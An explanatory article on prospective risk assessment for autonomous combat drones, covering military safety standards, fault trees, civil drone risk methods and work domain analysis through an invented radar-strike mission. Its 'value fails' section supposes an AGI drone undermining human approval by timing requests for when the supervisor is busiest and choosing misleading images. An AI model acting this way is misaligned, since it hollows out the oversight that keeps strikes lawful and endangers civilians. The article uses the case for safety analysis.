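# Human factors methods for prospective risk assessment of autonomous military drones

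## Combat drones and the task of assessing them before they exist

Prospective risk assessment means identifying what could go wrong with a system before anyone operates it. This is especially hard for autonomous combat drones. A combat drone, which researchers often call an uncrewed combat aerial vehicle (UCAV), is an uncrewed aircraft that can carry and use weapons. As these aircraft become more autonomous, software takes over decisions that pilots used to make, but people still have to direct them, maintain them and answer for what they do. Several methods for identifying how this arrangement might fail come from human factors, the study and design of how people work with machines and organisations.

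Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the study of "interactions among humans and other elements of a system". Practitioners apply what they learn to design, aiming to improve human well-being and overall system performance. The International Ergonomics Association adopted this definition in 2000, and *What is Ergonomics?*, a page from the Australian professional society HFESA, reproduces it. The American society, HFES, uses the same definition but acknowledges that exact definitions vary because the field draws on psychology, engineering, biomechanics, interface design and other disciplines.

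Human factors analysts are concerned with the performance of the whole system, so they study more than the aircraft. They treat people, technology, organisations and rules as a single sociotechnical system. For a combat drone, this system includes the pilots, commanders and maintainers, the rules on when the drone may use force, and the data links that carry orders and reports.

In early December 2026, four prototype US combat drones flew roughly 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida for a military exercise. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, point out that civil aviation rules tightly restrict where uncrewed aircraft may fly, so the Air Force would have needed clearances and, almost certainly, crewed aircraft flying alongside. They also quote Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, of the Air Force unit preparing the drones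 for service, on what the exercise should teach. Bartlett wanted to know whether the radio works and asked, "Does the button I push to say 'target' work properly?" Bartlett also hoped that pilots would come to trust the drones, and thought such lessons just as valuable as the technical ones. An engineer can test the button on a bench, but whether a pilot under pressure will press it at the right moment and correctly expect what the drone does next also depends on the pilot, the training and the display.

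### An illustrative mission

The following mission is fictional. It gives the definitions something to apply to, and gives different methods of assessment a common case.

A combat drone flies ahead of friendly aircraft to look for air defences, and finds a radar site. It sends the position, an image and its identification of the target to a supervisor, the human responsible for directing or overseeing one or more drones, and then requests permission to strike. The drone attacks if the supervisor agrees, and aborts if the supervisor refuses or withdraws permission while it is on its way. The data link that carries these messages can fail at any point. The mission does not specify what the drone does after that (carry on, circle, go home), because an assessment should inform that design choice.

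Other people shape the mission without taking part in it. A commander has set the rules on what the drone may attack, intelligence staff have supplied the descriptions it uses to recognise a radar, and maintainers have loaded and checked its software.

The material above is separate from the story that spread in 2023 about an AI drone that tried to "kill" its operator in a US Air Force simulation. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the service's chief of AI test and operations, had described the scenario at a conference in London. InsideHook reported that the Air Force denied it had happened.

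### Hazard, risk, failure mode and emergent risk

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, centres on finding such conditions; AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence procurement, describes a procedure that runs from development through use to disposal. In the radar mission, an out-of-date target description is a hazard because it could lead the drone to mistake a civilian weather radar for a military one.

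Risk has two meanings in this field. In conventional safety work, it means the likelihood of a harm together with its severity. In the human factors methods known as broken nodes and broken links, analysts assume that parts of a system model fail and work out what follows. They use "risk" for anything they find that could go wrong, without attaching a likelihood to it. The number of risks they find therefore does not measure how dangerous a drone is. A drone with two hundred identified risks could be safer than one with twenty if its analysts searched more thoroughly.

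A failure mode is a way that a part, task or interaction can fail. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, give an example from a made-up airport where an AI system advises air traffic controllers on landing order. They list ways that a single interaction, the controller looking at the recommendation, can fail. The recommended order might keep changing, make no sense to the controller, or take more thought to understand than the controller has time for.

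They then trace the problem's possible causes and effects. The cause might be data at the edge of what the designers planned for, or software whose output changes sharply when its input changes slightly. As a result, a controller who has met several baffling recommendations might start to ignore the system, or might accept its advice without understanding it. They can do the same for the drone's request for permission to strike, which could arrive late, without the image, or on time and complete but while the supervisor is busy with something else.

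An emergent risk arises from interactions between parts and cannot be seen in any part alone. For example, a drone's software might label a target "confirmed" once two of its sensors agree, as its specification requires, while the supervisor trained on an earlier system where "confirmed" meant that a human analyst had checked the image. The software works and the supervisor follows the training correctly, so inspecting either one would reveal no fault. Yet the supervisor may approve a strike on a target that no person has examined. Larwood and colleagues attribute much of the danger to this kind of interaction between operator and machine. Each runs its own cycle of observing and deciding, possibly at very different speeds, and the operator's intent can conflict with the machine's goals.

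### Drones in service, drones in testing and imagined drones

The term "autonomous drone" is used loosely, and a finding about one aircraft called that may not hold for another. Assessments need to distinguish between remotely piloted drones already in service, semi-autonomous drones now in testing, and hypothetical drones run by artificial general intelligence.

The MQ-9 Reaper is a remotely piloted drone whose crew flies it from the ground over a data link and decides when to use its weapons. If a Reaper flew the radar mission, its crew would judge whether the shape on the screen was a radar. An analyst who wants to know how this could go wrong can interview crews and study past accidents.

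With a semi-autonomous drone, a person assigns tasks and software determines how to do them. The leading US example is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a class of drone meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force is testing two designs, the YFQ-42A Vengeance from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A Fury from Anduril. The YFQ-42A began flight tests in August 2025, less than two years after the programme's launch, according to the Air Force Test Center. By February 2026 it had flown its first semi-autonomous mission. Air Force Times reported that it carried out a ground operator's commands for more than four hours during that mission.

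In the tests of autumn 2026, the supervisor was airborne. In early October the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed a single YFQ-44A in flight. D'Urso's *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (2026) relays the Air Force's account that the pilot issued "high-level tactical directives", which the drone's own software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. Crewed fighters had flown beside both designs during the summer, but without controlling them. The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026) gives examples of such directives from an earlier test with a stand-in aircraft, the MQ-20 Avenger, in which an F-22 pilot had the drone change its waypoints, fly patrols and carry out simulated engagements. The pilot in these tests directed a drone while also flying a fighter, and how much of that a person can manage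 is a separate research question.

Several of the drones flew in formation on 26 October, a date given by Shield AI, whose Hivemind software flew them (Comoglio, 2026, *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*). Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that this was the first formation flight for these aircraft, and that they also practised tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range.

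Both designs have now also fired a missile, the Fury in July and the Vengeance in November. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) reports that both shots were at digital targets over the Mojave Desert. The tests are good evidence that the aircraft can release a weapon, but much weaker evidence about the harder parts of the radar mission, such as telling a real site from a decoy or calling off an attack already under way.

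In December, two aircraft of each design flew to Florida for Emerald Flag, an exercise focused on networks and on command and control. It is their first large exercise alongside crewed fighters, but a drone of the same general type, Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which is outside the CCA programme, took part in another large exercise earlier in the year. Bartlett expected the CCA portion of Emerald Flag to be small. The Air Force told DefenseScoop that it will release only "limited details" afterwards, so outside analysts may learn little from the exercise.

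Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the range of intellectual tasks that humans can. Paul Salmon, a human factors researcher in Australia, leads a project on two imagined AGI systems. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, Salmon names them as MILTON, which manages road traffic, and the Executor, an uncrewed combat aircraft system. Salmon's team first wrote about the Executor in *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (2022), which presented AGI as the next generation of AI. Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024) returned to the Executor in *When tomorrow comes*, where they wrote that AGI's risks were difficult to identify in advance because AGI did not yet exist.

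An AGI-run drone on the radar mission might find the site and ask permission, but it might also judge that the radar was the wrong target, propose a different plan, or argue with the supervisor. No such drone exists yet, so analysts can't interview its operators or read its accident reports. They first have to describe the aircraft and the world around it, and any conclusion depends on that description.

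### Why assess so early

The central problem in prospective assessment is that a design is cheapest to change before the system is in use, when there is no operating experience to show what needs changing.

Stecklein, in a conference paper from NASA's Johnson Space Center, put numbers on the expense for systems such as a military aircraft or a small communications satellite. The paper concerns requirements errors, which are mistakes in the statement of what a system must do. If correcting one costs 1 unit while the requirements are still being written, the cost grows as follows:

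| Phase in which engineers find the error | Cost of correcting it |
|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 unit |
| Design | 3–8 units |
| Manufacturing | 7–16 units |
| Integration and test | 21–78 units |
| Operation | 29 to more than 1,500 units |

The highest figure for the operation phase is more than fifty times the lowest, so the figures are much better evidence of growth than of any particular multiple. The radar mission illustrates the reason for the growth. Suppose the drone is required to complete its last approved task if it loses its data link, and somebody realises that the supervisor might have been about to cancel the strike. While the drone is still a written specification, the correction takes one sentence. Once the drone is flying, the correction takes new software, new tests, new instructions for supervisors and perhaps new rules from the commander, and every supervisor has to unlearn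 the old behaviour.

The CCA programme shows how early major commitments can be made. The Air Force awarded production contracts for both designs in June 2026, before the first missile shot, before an F-22 pilot had directed one of the drones, and before the Emerald Flag exercise. DefenseScoop reports a goal of buying more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, and Trevithick and Altman describe plans for a fleet of at least 500 by 2032. Any findings from the exercise about trust or the "target" button will come after the Air Force has ordered aircraft.

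Like many systems engineers, Larwood and colleagues call for a "left shift" on the project timeline, which would move the analysis of AI failures into the design stages. The argument is sensible, but their airport is an illustration, so it cannot show that early analysis has saved a real project money or prevented an accident.

The cost problem may be milder for these drones than for older aircraft. The Air Force buys the mission software separately from the airframe, and Shield AI (2026) said in June, when it announced its production contract, that the service can upgrade that software independently of the aircraft. If this works as the company describes, correcting a bad rule for handling lost links could cost far less than correcting a badly shaped wing.

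Frequent software upgrades help with errors in the code, but they do much less for errors in the cockpit display, the training or the division of work between pilot and drone, which are the errors human factors analysts mostly look for. Frequent upgrades can also make the drone harder to supervise, because a supervisor's experience with one version of the software may be a poor guide to how the next one behaves.

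## Hazard analysis for conventional weapon systems

Safety engineers assessed the risks of weapons in advance long before anyone proposed an autonomous combat drone. The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882, dates from 1969, and any newer method has to improve on or add to the practice that developed around it.

The version in force is MIL-STD-882E with Change 1, dated 27 September 2023. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists it as current, and an instruction issued by the Department of the Air Force (2026) in May still cites revision E. Change 1 extended the standard to cover civilian harm. The amendments listed in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023) do not include changes to the 2012 risk matrix or software tables. Change 1 grew out of a Pentagon plan to protect civilians, which called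 for safety reviewers to consider features such as a way to abort an attack after launch. The supervisor in the radar mission depends on a similar feature.

### Severity, probability and the risk matrix

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (revision E, base text, 2012) applies the conventional meaning of risk to mishaps, which are events that cause unintentional death, injury or damage. Destroying a civilian weather radar by mistake is therefore a mishap, unlike destroying the radar site that the commander meant to hit.

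Analysts put each hazard into one of four severity classes. Catastrophic covers any death and any loss of $10 million or more. Critical covers permanent partial disability, injuries that put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. Marginal and Negligible cover lesser injuries and smaller losses. Analysts then choose a probability level and read the rating from a matrix:

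| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated, applies only when the hazard no longer exists, which training and warnings cannot achieve. If the risk is rated Serious or High, a representative of the weapon's users must agree before the responsible authority accepts it.

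Under the standard, analysts should preferably use measured rates. Where none exist, they rely on verbal descriptions, such as "unlikely, but possible" for the Remote level. Improbable generally means a probability of less than one in a million. That threshold is less scientific than it looks. A committee picked the numbers, according to slides on the standard's history from the NDIA, a US defence industry association. The slides also record that one in a million came from munitions work and "seemed 'unapproachable'".

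### Working up from parts and down from accidents

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with the parts. Engineers take each part in turn, list the ways it can fail, trace what each failure does to the whole system, and grade the severity. A few invented rows for the radar mission might look like this:

| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main radio | Stops receiving | An order to abort may not arrive, and the drone may hit a target the supervisor has ruled out | Catastrophic |
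| Camera | Sends an old image | The supervisor approves a strike without seeing that people have arrived | Catastrophic |
| Weapon latch | Sticks shut | The drone lands with a live weapon attached | Catastrophic |
| Video recorder | Stops recording | Investigators have less evidence afterwards | Negligible |

A failure that could kill even one person belongs in the highest severity class, Catastrophic. Many of the table's entries for an armed drone therefore fall in this class, and analysts have to rank them mainly by probability. The table also treats each failure separately, although a radio failure matters much less if a second link still works.

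Fault tree analysis deals with combinations. Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, in *AV-PsySafe*, a study of self-driving cars, note that safety engineers usually mix top-down and bottom-up techniques so as to miss less. A fault tree is top-down. Engineers choose one unwanted outcome, the top event, and work backwards to its causes, joining them with logic gates. An OR gate passes a failure upwards if any of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate only if all of them do. For two independent inputs with probabilities P₁ and P₂, the formulas are:

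- OR gate: P = P₁ + P₂ − P₁P₂
- AND gate: P = P₁ × P₂

The OR formula subtracts the product because the sum double-counts the cases where both inputs occur. With more than two inputs, an AND gate multiplies all their probabilities, and an OR gate gives 1 minus the probability that none of them occurs.

Suppose the supervisor withdraws permission while the drone is on its way to the radar site. The top event is that the drone attacks anyway because the order never arrives. The drone has a main link and a backup, and all these numbers are invented:

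| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Jamming blocks the main link | 0.03 |
| The main radio breaks down | 0.002 |
| The backup link is down | 0.05 |
| The software continues the attack after losing both links | 1 |

The last figure follows a convention in the US services' software safety handbook. Engineers assume that software always fails unless they have analysis to support a lower probability of failure (quoted in Smith, 2018, *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*).

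Either jamming or a broken radio is enough to cut the main link, so an OR gate combines them, giving a probability of 0.03 + 0.002 − 0.00006 = 0.03194. The order fails to arrive only if the backup is also down, so an AND gate gives 0.03194 × 0.05, or about 0.0016. The software has a probability of 1, which leaves the result unchanged. The drone would therefore attack against orders in about 16 of every 10,000 missions in which the supervisor tried to stop it.

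The matrix uses the probability over an aircraft's lifetime, so the engineers also need to know how often supervisors cancel strikes and how many missions each drone flies. If supervisors cancel one strike in 50 and each drone flies 200 missions, the chance of at least one such attack in a drone's lifetime is about 0.0064. This is above the range for the Remote probability level, which the NDIA slides give as one in a million to one in a thousand for the standard's previous revision. On that scale, with a Catastrophic severity, the risk is High.

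A hardware timer could lock the weapon unless a signal from the supervisor keeps resetting it. If the timer fails once in 10,000 attempts, the lifetime probability of the hazard drops to about six in ten million, because the hazard now occurs only if the timer also fails (an AND gate). The hazard is then Improbable and rates Medium.

This calculation treats the two links as independent. If the engineers instead assume that the same jamming can knock out both, the chance of losing them together rises from 0.0016 to about 0.03, although no part has become less reliable. Even with the timer, the lifetime figure then rises to about twelve in a million, and the rating goes back up to Serious.

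### Grading software by its authority

The Department of Defense does not ask engineers to rate software by probability alone. According to the standard, the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to determine and "cannot be based on historical data", because most software is specific to one application. Engineers instead grade each function by how much authority it has over a hazard and how severe the mishap could be. The grade sets the amount of checking the project must do. For a Catastrophic hazard it works like this:

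| Category | Authority of the software | Required checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Commands hazardous hardware, and nothing else can step in to prevent the mishap | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Commands hazardous hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | The same as category 1 |
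| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues a command that something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant safeguards | The same, without the code analysis |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator who need not act to avoid a mishap | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither commands hazardous hardware nor supplies safety information | None |

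If a project skips the work required for the top grade, its engineers must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the work or ask for formal acceptance of the risk.

"Autonomous" here means that the software has no outside safeguards, regardless of how sophisticated it is. A few lines of code that make the drone finish its attack when the link drops would be Autonomous if nothing else could stop the weapon. With the hardware timer, the same code would be Semi-autonomous. Target-recognition software could get a lower grade than either if enough independent checks stood between its output and the strike. The supervisor is an obvious candidate, but a supervisor who sees only the image that the drone selected isn't fully independent of the drone.

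Smith proposed using fault trees to check these grades. The engineer sets the software's failure probability to 1 and calculates the probability of the top event, the mishap. If that is also 1, nothing else is preventing the mishap and the function belongs in category 1. Smith suggested category 2 for probabilities between one in a thousand and one in 100 million, and category 3 for smaller ones. In a trial on a fictitious launcher, the probability of an accidental launch was about one in a million, which suggested category 2.

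The first step is a useful check. The numerical bands are weaker because they follow from Smith's assumed failure rates of one in 10,000 for hardware and one in 1,000 for operators. One of Smith's sample trees for category 2 produces the same answer as one for category 3. Smith also notes that extra hardware or operator checks can lower a function's category and save money on analysis. For a Catastrophic hazard, though, moving from category 1 to category 2 saves nothing because both require the same checking.

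### Putting a number on human error

Human reliability analysis is meant to produce figures like Smith's one in 1,000 for operators. Analysts break a job into steps, give each step a basic probability of error, and adjust it for conditions such as time pressure, training and display quality. The result can go into a fault tree alongside hardware failures.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a supervisor who should cancel a strike fails to do so 3 times in 1,000 under good conditions. Time pressure multiplies that by five and a cluttered display by two, which gives 0.03, about nineteen times the 0.0016 from losing both links. The timer would not help, because the link is working and the supervisor has not withdrawn permission. An engineer who had modelled only the radios would have spent the safety budget on the smaller risk.

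The weak point is the source of the multipliers, which are most credible for tasks that many people have done many times. Few pilots have directed a combat drone while flying a fighter. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviewed techniques from other industries for use on catastrophic AI risks but excluded those meant to keep people reliable on routine tasks. It noted that such techniques might become more relevant later.

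### Four assumptions, tested on software that learns

Engineers who use these methods generally assume that they know the design, that each part either works or fails, that past experience can supply failure rates, and that failures are either independent or linked in ways they have modelled. If the drone recognises radars with a neural network, which is software that learns patterns from labelled example images, all four assumptions become less reliable, some more than others.

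Engineers can print every number in a neural network, so in one sense they know its design. But its behaviour comes from the training images, and the code that runs it is mostly general-purpose arithmetic. So code analysis, the most demanding check in the standard, would reveal little about whether the drone will mistake a snow-covered weather radar for a military one. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024), a briefing from the US Army's aviation and missile safety office, places many of the safety concerns outside the code, in the coverage of the training data, the trimming of the network to make it smaller, and whether the testing is independent of the training.

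Dividing parts into working and failed suits a radio much better than a recognition network. The camera, processor and code may all meet their specifications when the network mislabels the weather radar. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard for cases like this, in which a system operates as intended but meets conditions beyond its abilities. A fault tree can still include the event "network mislabels a civilian radar", provided someone has thought of it.

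Engineers can estimate the failure rate of learned software more easily than that of ordinary code, by showing the network thousands of labelled images and counting its mistakes. That rate applies only to images like those in the test, however, and an enemy has every reason to present different ones. Low rates also take many trials to establish. If a system completes *n* independent trials without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and one in a million takes about three million. After retraining, engineers have to repeat the trials unless they can show that the old results still apply.

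The assumption that failures are independent may be the one most likely to mislead. Two radios from different makers probably won't break in the same minute, but two drones running the same neural network will tend to make the same mistake about the same building, so a second drone's agreement adds little evidence. Fault trees can include shared causes, as the jamming example showed, but only those that engineers already suspect.

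Mutuel reports that the Army office has begun to adapt its software grading for AI and expects to assess systems up to those in which AI makes decisions that a human can override. He concludes that existing hazard analyses "may be ill suited" to the flexibility and uncertainty of some AI systems. Mutuel recommends adding Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe commands, but calls this kind of analysis "not a complete solution". DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group found 62 gaps in the standard, and that a revision F would follow if the responsible council approved. Mutuel lists AI among the planned topics for that revision.

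### What the older methods still do well

Conventional analysis can begin before a design is finished. Revision E includes a preliminary hazard list and a preliminary hazard analysis, which engineers can carry out on a concept. They list what could go wrong with an aircraft of this kind, drawing on mishaps with similar systems, and give each hazard a first rating that they revise as the design develops. For the radar mission, they could list "drone attacks after losing contact" before anyone had chosen a radio.

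The standard defines a system as including personnel and services as well as hardware and software, and it directs analysts to consider human interfaces and users' knowledge and abilities. It also offers a separate task for hazards that arise when several systems operate together. A good team could find many human problems this way, but the standard provides less help with the search than a method built around human tasks would, so the results depend more on who is on the team.

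Researchers have also adapted the older techniques to AI. Koessler and Schuett cite versions of FMEA and preliminary hazard analysis. They doubt that fault trees alone can give much insight into catastrophic AI risks, which involve political and social factors as well as failed components, but think variations of them could be very useful.

There is little reason to replace conventional hazard analysis methods for an AI-run drone's hardware. The drone would still have engines, latches, batteries and radios, which wear out in ways that engineers have measured, and a fault tree will quickly show whether the failure of one cheap part can defeat every safeguard.

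### A current method for civil drones

Civil aviation already uses these tools for prospective assessment. In Europe, drone operators in the medium-risk "specific" category generally have to assess an operation before they get permission to fly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommends the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for this.

The operator describes the planned flight, then grades the risk to people on the ground and the risk to other aircraft, lowering either grade if there are measures that reduce that risk. The two grades together give a level from I to VI, which determines how robustly the operator must meet seventeen safety objectives, including ones for equipment, crew training and procedures. Robustness depends on how much safety a measure adds and how good the proof is. For some objectives, the operator's own declaration is enough at low robustness,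 but high robustness requires validation by a competent third party.

SORA builds on the bow-tie diagram. Loss of control of the flight is in the middle, with its causes on the left, its consequences on the right and safeguards along the paths between them. The left half is in effect a fault tree. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2026) recommends the same diagram for managing strategic safety risks. It also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, where a system is too novel or complex for a single risk assessment.

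*A prospective method to support Unmanned Aircraft Systems operators in the application* (González-Pérez, Gómez-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) combines SORA, bow-ties and fault trees into one procedure, the Fish Shoal Method. The method uses the gate formulas to estimate how likely each safety objective is to fail, so an operator can see whether the whole operation meets its target. The paper applies it to a real drone operation, focusing on the objective that crews have sound procedures and follow them.

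In one worked example, the numerical targets for human factors objectives were too demanding, even for low-risk flights, though this may not hold for every operation. The finding fits a wider shortage of guidance. González-Pérez and colleagues report that a European project looked for existing standards that would satisfy the procedures objective at its medium and high levels, and judged none suitable. To assess how complex a procedure is, EASA recommends a scale on which people rate their own workload.

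A combat drone would be harder to assess this way. The operator in the worked example could describe an aircraft, a crew and a flight plan, and faced no enemy trying to jam the link or disguise the target.

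## Modelling a future drone and the failure of its parts

A combat drone run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) would change the work of everyone around it, so analysts can't describe it by simply adding a cleverer drone to today's air force.

Human factors researchers call this the envisioned world problem. Woods and Dekker (2000), quoted in Miller and Feigh's *Addressing the envisioned world problem* (2019), asked how studies of present-day work can inform a design when the new technology will transform that work, along with "what it means to be an expert, and the paths to failure".

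In the radar mission, an expert today can look at a shape on a screen and judge whether it is a radar. The supervisor of an AGI-run drone might instead have to judge whether to believe the drone's argument that the shape is a radar. Skill at reading images would then matter less, and supervisors could make a new kind of error, approving a strike because the drone's argument persuaded them. Today's Reaper crews would be unlikely to mention this in interviews.

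Miller and Feigh list four difficulties that Woods and Dekker identified in predicting how a technology will change work. People can imagine many versions of the change. Their ideas can contradict what research has found about the effects of such changes. Each version leaves much of the future work vague. Advocates tend to be overconfident that the consequences they predict, and no others, will follow. Miller and Feigh cite air traffic controllers who rejected electronic versions of their flight strips, and an automated air traffic control system that never entered service despite 14 years and $5 billion. They blame the automated system's failure on a narrow focus on technology and a poor definition of the future work, though one failed project is weak evidence for a general rule.

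### What counts as an envisioned world

An envisioned world is a detailed description of a future system and its setting, which analysts build to have something to analyse. For an AGI-run drone, it would cover what the drone can do, who owns it, who supervises it, what else is flying and which laws apply.

The radar mission is a scenario, a single course of events that could take place in many different envisioned worlds. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, but analysts can build an envisioned world without claiming that it will come about, and they can learn from it even if it never does. An envisioned world also covers more than a specification of what to build, because it includes things outside the engineers' control, such as a commander's habits or an enemy's decoys.

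These distinctions are less clear in practice. The safety researcher Hollnagel (2023) describes design as "telling stories about the future". Analysts also have little reason to spend months on a world they consider impossible, so choosing a world to study involves at least a rough forecast.

### Five levels, from purposes to objects

Work domain analysis (WDA) maps a system from its purposes down to its physical objects. *Work Domain Analysis* (Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan, 2005), a report from Australia's defence research organisation, explains the method using the example of a home. An analyst who watches the inhabitants will record that they come in through the front door, but may never see them climb through a window after forgetting their keys. An analyst using WDA instead maps the walls, doors and windows, so the map includes both routes whether or not anyone has used them. This makes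 the method attractive for a system that has no users to watch.

The map has five levels and is known as an abstraction hierarchy. A small one for the radar mission could look like this:

| Level | What belongs there | Radar mission |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purposes | What the system is for, and the limits that the outside world places on it | Protect friendly aircraft from air defences; obey the law of war |
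| Values and priority measures | Criteria for judging progress and for deciding which functions get resources | Radar sites disabled; compliance with the rules of engagement; civilian harm avoided |
| Purpose-related functions | What the system must do to achieve its purposes | Find sites; identify targets; obtain permission; strike; abort |
| Object-related processes | What the physical objects can do, and their limits | Taking images; comparing them with target descriptions; carrying messages; releasing a missile |
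| Physical objects | The things themselves | Camera, computer, radios, supervisor's display, missile |

The rules of engagement are the commander's rules on when the drone may use force.

Analysts draw links between elements on neighbouring levels. Links upwards from an element show why it is needed, and links downwards show how it is achieved. "Identify targets" links up to avoiding civilian harm, because misidentifying a target could kill bystanders. It links down to taking images and comparing them with target descriptions, and those link down to the camera and the computer.

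Naikar and colleagues give several rules for building the hierarchy. Elements should be general categories, so a home's hierarchy includes cooking but not boiling pasta. They should not be steps in a procedure, because a list of steps fits only the situation the analyst had in mind. Each level should describe the system in different terms. Novices often only add detail at lower levels, which produces a longer description of the same thing.

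Elements of the hierarchy can conflict. A family may want to add a second storey that planning rules forbid, and a commander may want air defences destroyed faster than the drone can establish that each target is lawful. The hierarchy shows both demands together, so an analyst can ask how the drone or its supervisor would choose between them, but it doesn't resolve the conflict.

The hierarchy does not specify who or what performs each function. A Reaper's crew, a semi-autonomous drone's software or an AGI could each identify targets, so much of the same hierarchy could describe all three. Miller and Feigh argue that the constraints on existing work will usually persist, and that the top three levels, combined with models of how people make decisions, can link existing and future work. Their argument is persuasive for the drone's purposes, since air forces will presumably still want to protect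 their aircraft, but less so for its functions. For example, an AGI-run drone might propose its own plan, a function that no one would find by studying a Reaper.

Naikar and colleagues report that their organisation had already used cognitive work analysis, the wider framework to which WDA belongs, in military purchasing to compare competing designs for an airborne early warning aircraft. Those designs were for a crewed aircraft of a familiar type, so the analysts had much less to imagine than analysts modelling a future drone.

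### Failing one element at a time

In the broken nodes method (WDA-BN), analysts take each node (element) of the hierarchy in turn, assume that it has failed, and work out what could follow.

In *Pathways to Failure*, Salmon, Lenne and colleagues tried a closely related procedure on railway level crossings. They built a hierarchy from on-road studies of drivers, surveys, interviews and a workshop with rail specialists. One analyst then looked for functions whose failure could cause a collision, starting with keeping road users and trains apart. The analyst looked for other functions whose failure could defeat this one, such as alerting drivers to a train, and followed the links down to the lights, bells and gates. The analyst then listed ways each of these could be broken or missing, and rated the resulting pathways low, medium or high for probability and criticality.

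In one pathway, a shortage of funds left a crossing badly maintained, its warning lights failed, and nobody was monitoring performance closely enough to notice. An engineer who inspected only the lights would have found the fault but missed the inadequate monitoring that let it persist.

The team also found a pathway that matched a real crash at Kerang, Australia, in 2007, when a truck driver apparently unaware of an approaching train drove into the crossing and 11 passengers died. But four of the team's five members had already published a study of that crash, so the match is evidence that the hierarchy can represent a known accident, but little evidence of whether it can predict an unknown one. The team called its study "highly exploratory" and recommended a proper test in which analysts record their predictions and then compare them with later accidents.

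For the radar mission, failing one element at each level might produce the following:

| Level | Element | How it fails | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical objects | Supervisor's display | Goes dark while a request is waiting | The supervisor must refuse, or approve without seeing the target |
| Object-related processes | Taking images | Smoke hides half the site | The supervisor approves a strike without seeing the people behind the radar |
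| Purpose-related functions | Abort | The drone breaks off but doesn't tell the aircraft behind it | They fly on towards a radar that is still working |
| Values and priority measures | Compliance with the rules of engagement | Carries no weight when the drone chooses between plans | The drone disables more sites by breaking the commander's rules |
| Functional purposes | Protect friendly aircraft | The drone keeps pursuing it after the aircraft have turned back | It attacks a site that no longer threatens them |

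The first two rows could have come from a conventional failure modes table. Identifying the third requires looking beyond the drone, because the abort worked and the danger was to someone else. The last two rows involve no breakdown.

### What happens when a value fails

Suppose the commander judges the drone by how many radar sites it disables before friendly aircraft arrive, and that the rules of engagement require a person to approve every strike after seeing a current image. In the hierarchy, "obtain permission" therefore links upward to compliance with those rules.

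If this value fails, the drone gives it no weight. The drone must still request approval, because its software won't release a missile without it. But it no longer has a reason to ensure that the approval is meaningful, and requesting it takes time, which counts against the drone on the remaining measure. A drone capable enough to plan around this obstacle could send its requests when the supervisor is busiest, or pick the image in which a doubtful building looks most like a radar.

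No part has broken, and the log contains an approval for every strike. This drone also disables more sites than one that follows the spirit of the rules. A failure modes table built from the drone's parts would be unlikely to include this case, because the camera, radio and missile all work as they should. A fault tree could include it only if an engineer had thought of it. The broken nodes method gives the value its own place in the hierarchy, so the analyst has to consider what happens when it fails, as with every other node.

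*It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* used this method to assess the Executor, the imagined AGI-run combat drone, and reached a similar conclusion. It found that the most critical risks came from an AGI pursuing goals at the expense of other values, or becoming too intelligent for people to manage, rather than from poor performance.

A value can fail in a system without an AGI. A human crew may start to treat approval as a formality if its commander rewards only the number of strikes. In a drone with simple software, the failure would more likely lie with the people who wrote its targets, because the software couldn't invent a way round the supervisor. An AGI could find ways that neither its designers nor its supervisor had considered.

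That is also a weakness of the method. The hierarchy led to the question of what happens if compliance carries no weight, but the idea of choosing a misleading image came from imagining what a clever drone might do, and another analyst might have imagined something else. The procedure has no equivalent of the gate formulas in a fault tree, which give two engineers the same answer if they start with the same tree and the same numbers.

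### How researchers built MILTON's world

A real hierarchy for an AGI system takes much more work than the small one above. *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (2023) describes how a team including Salmon built the world of MILTON, the imagined AGI that manages road traffic.

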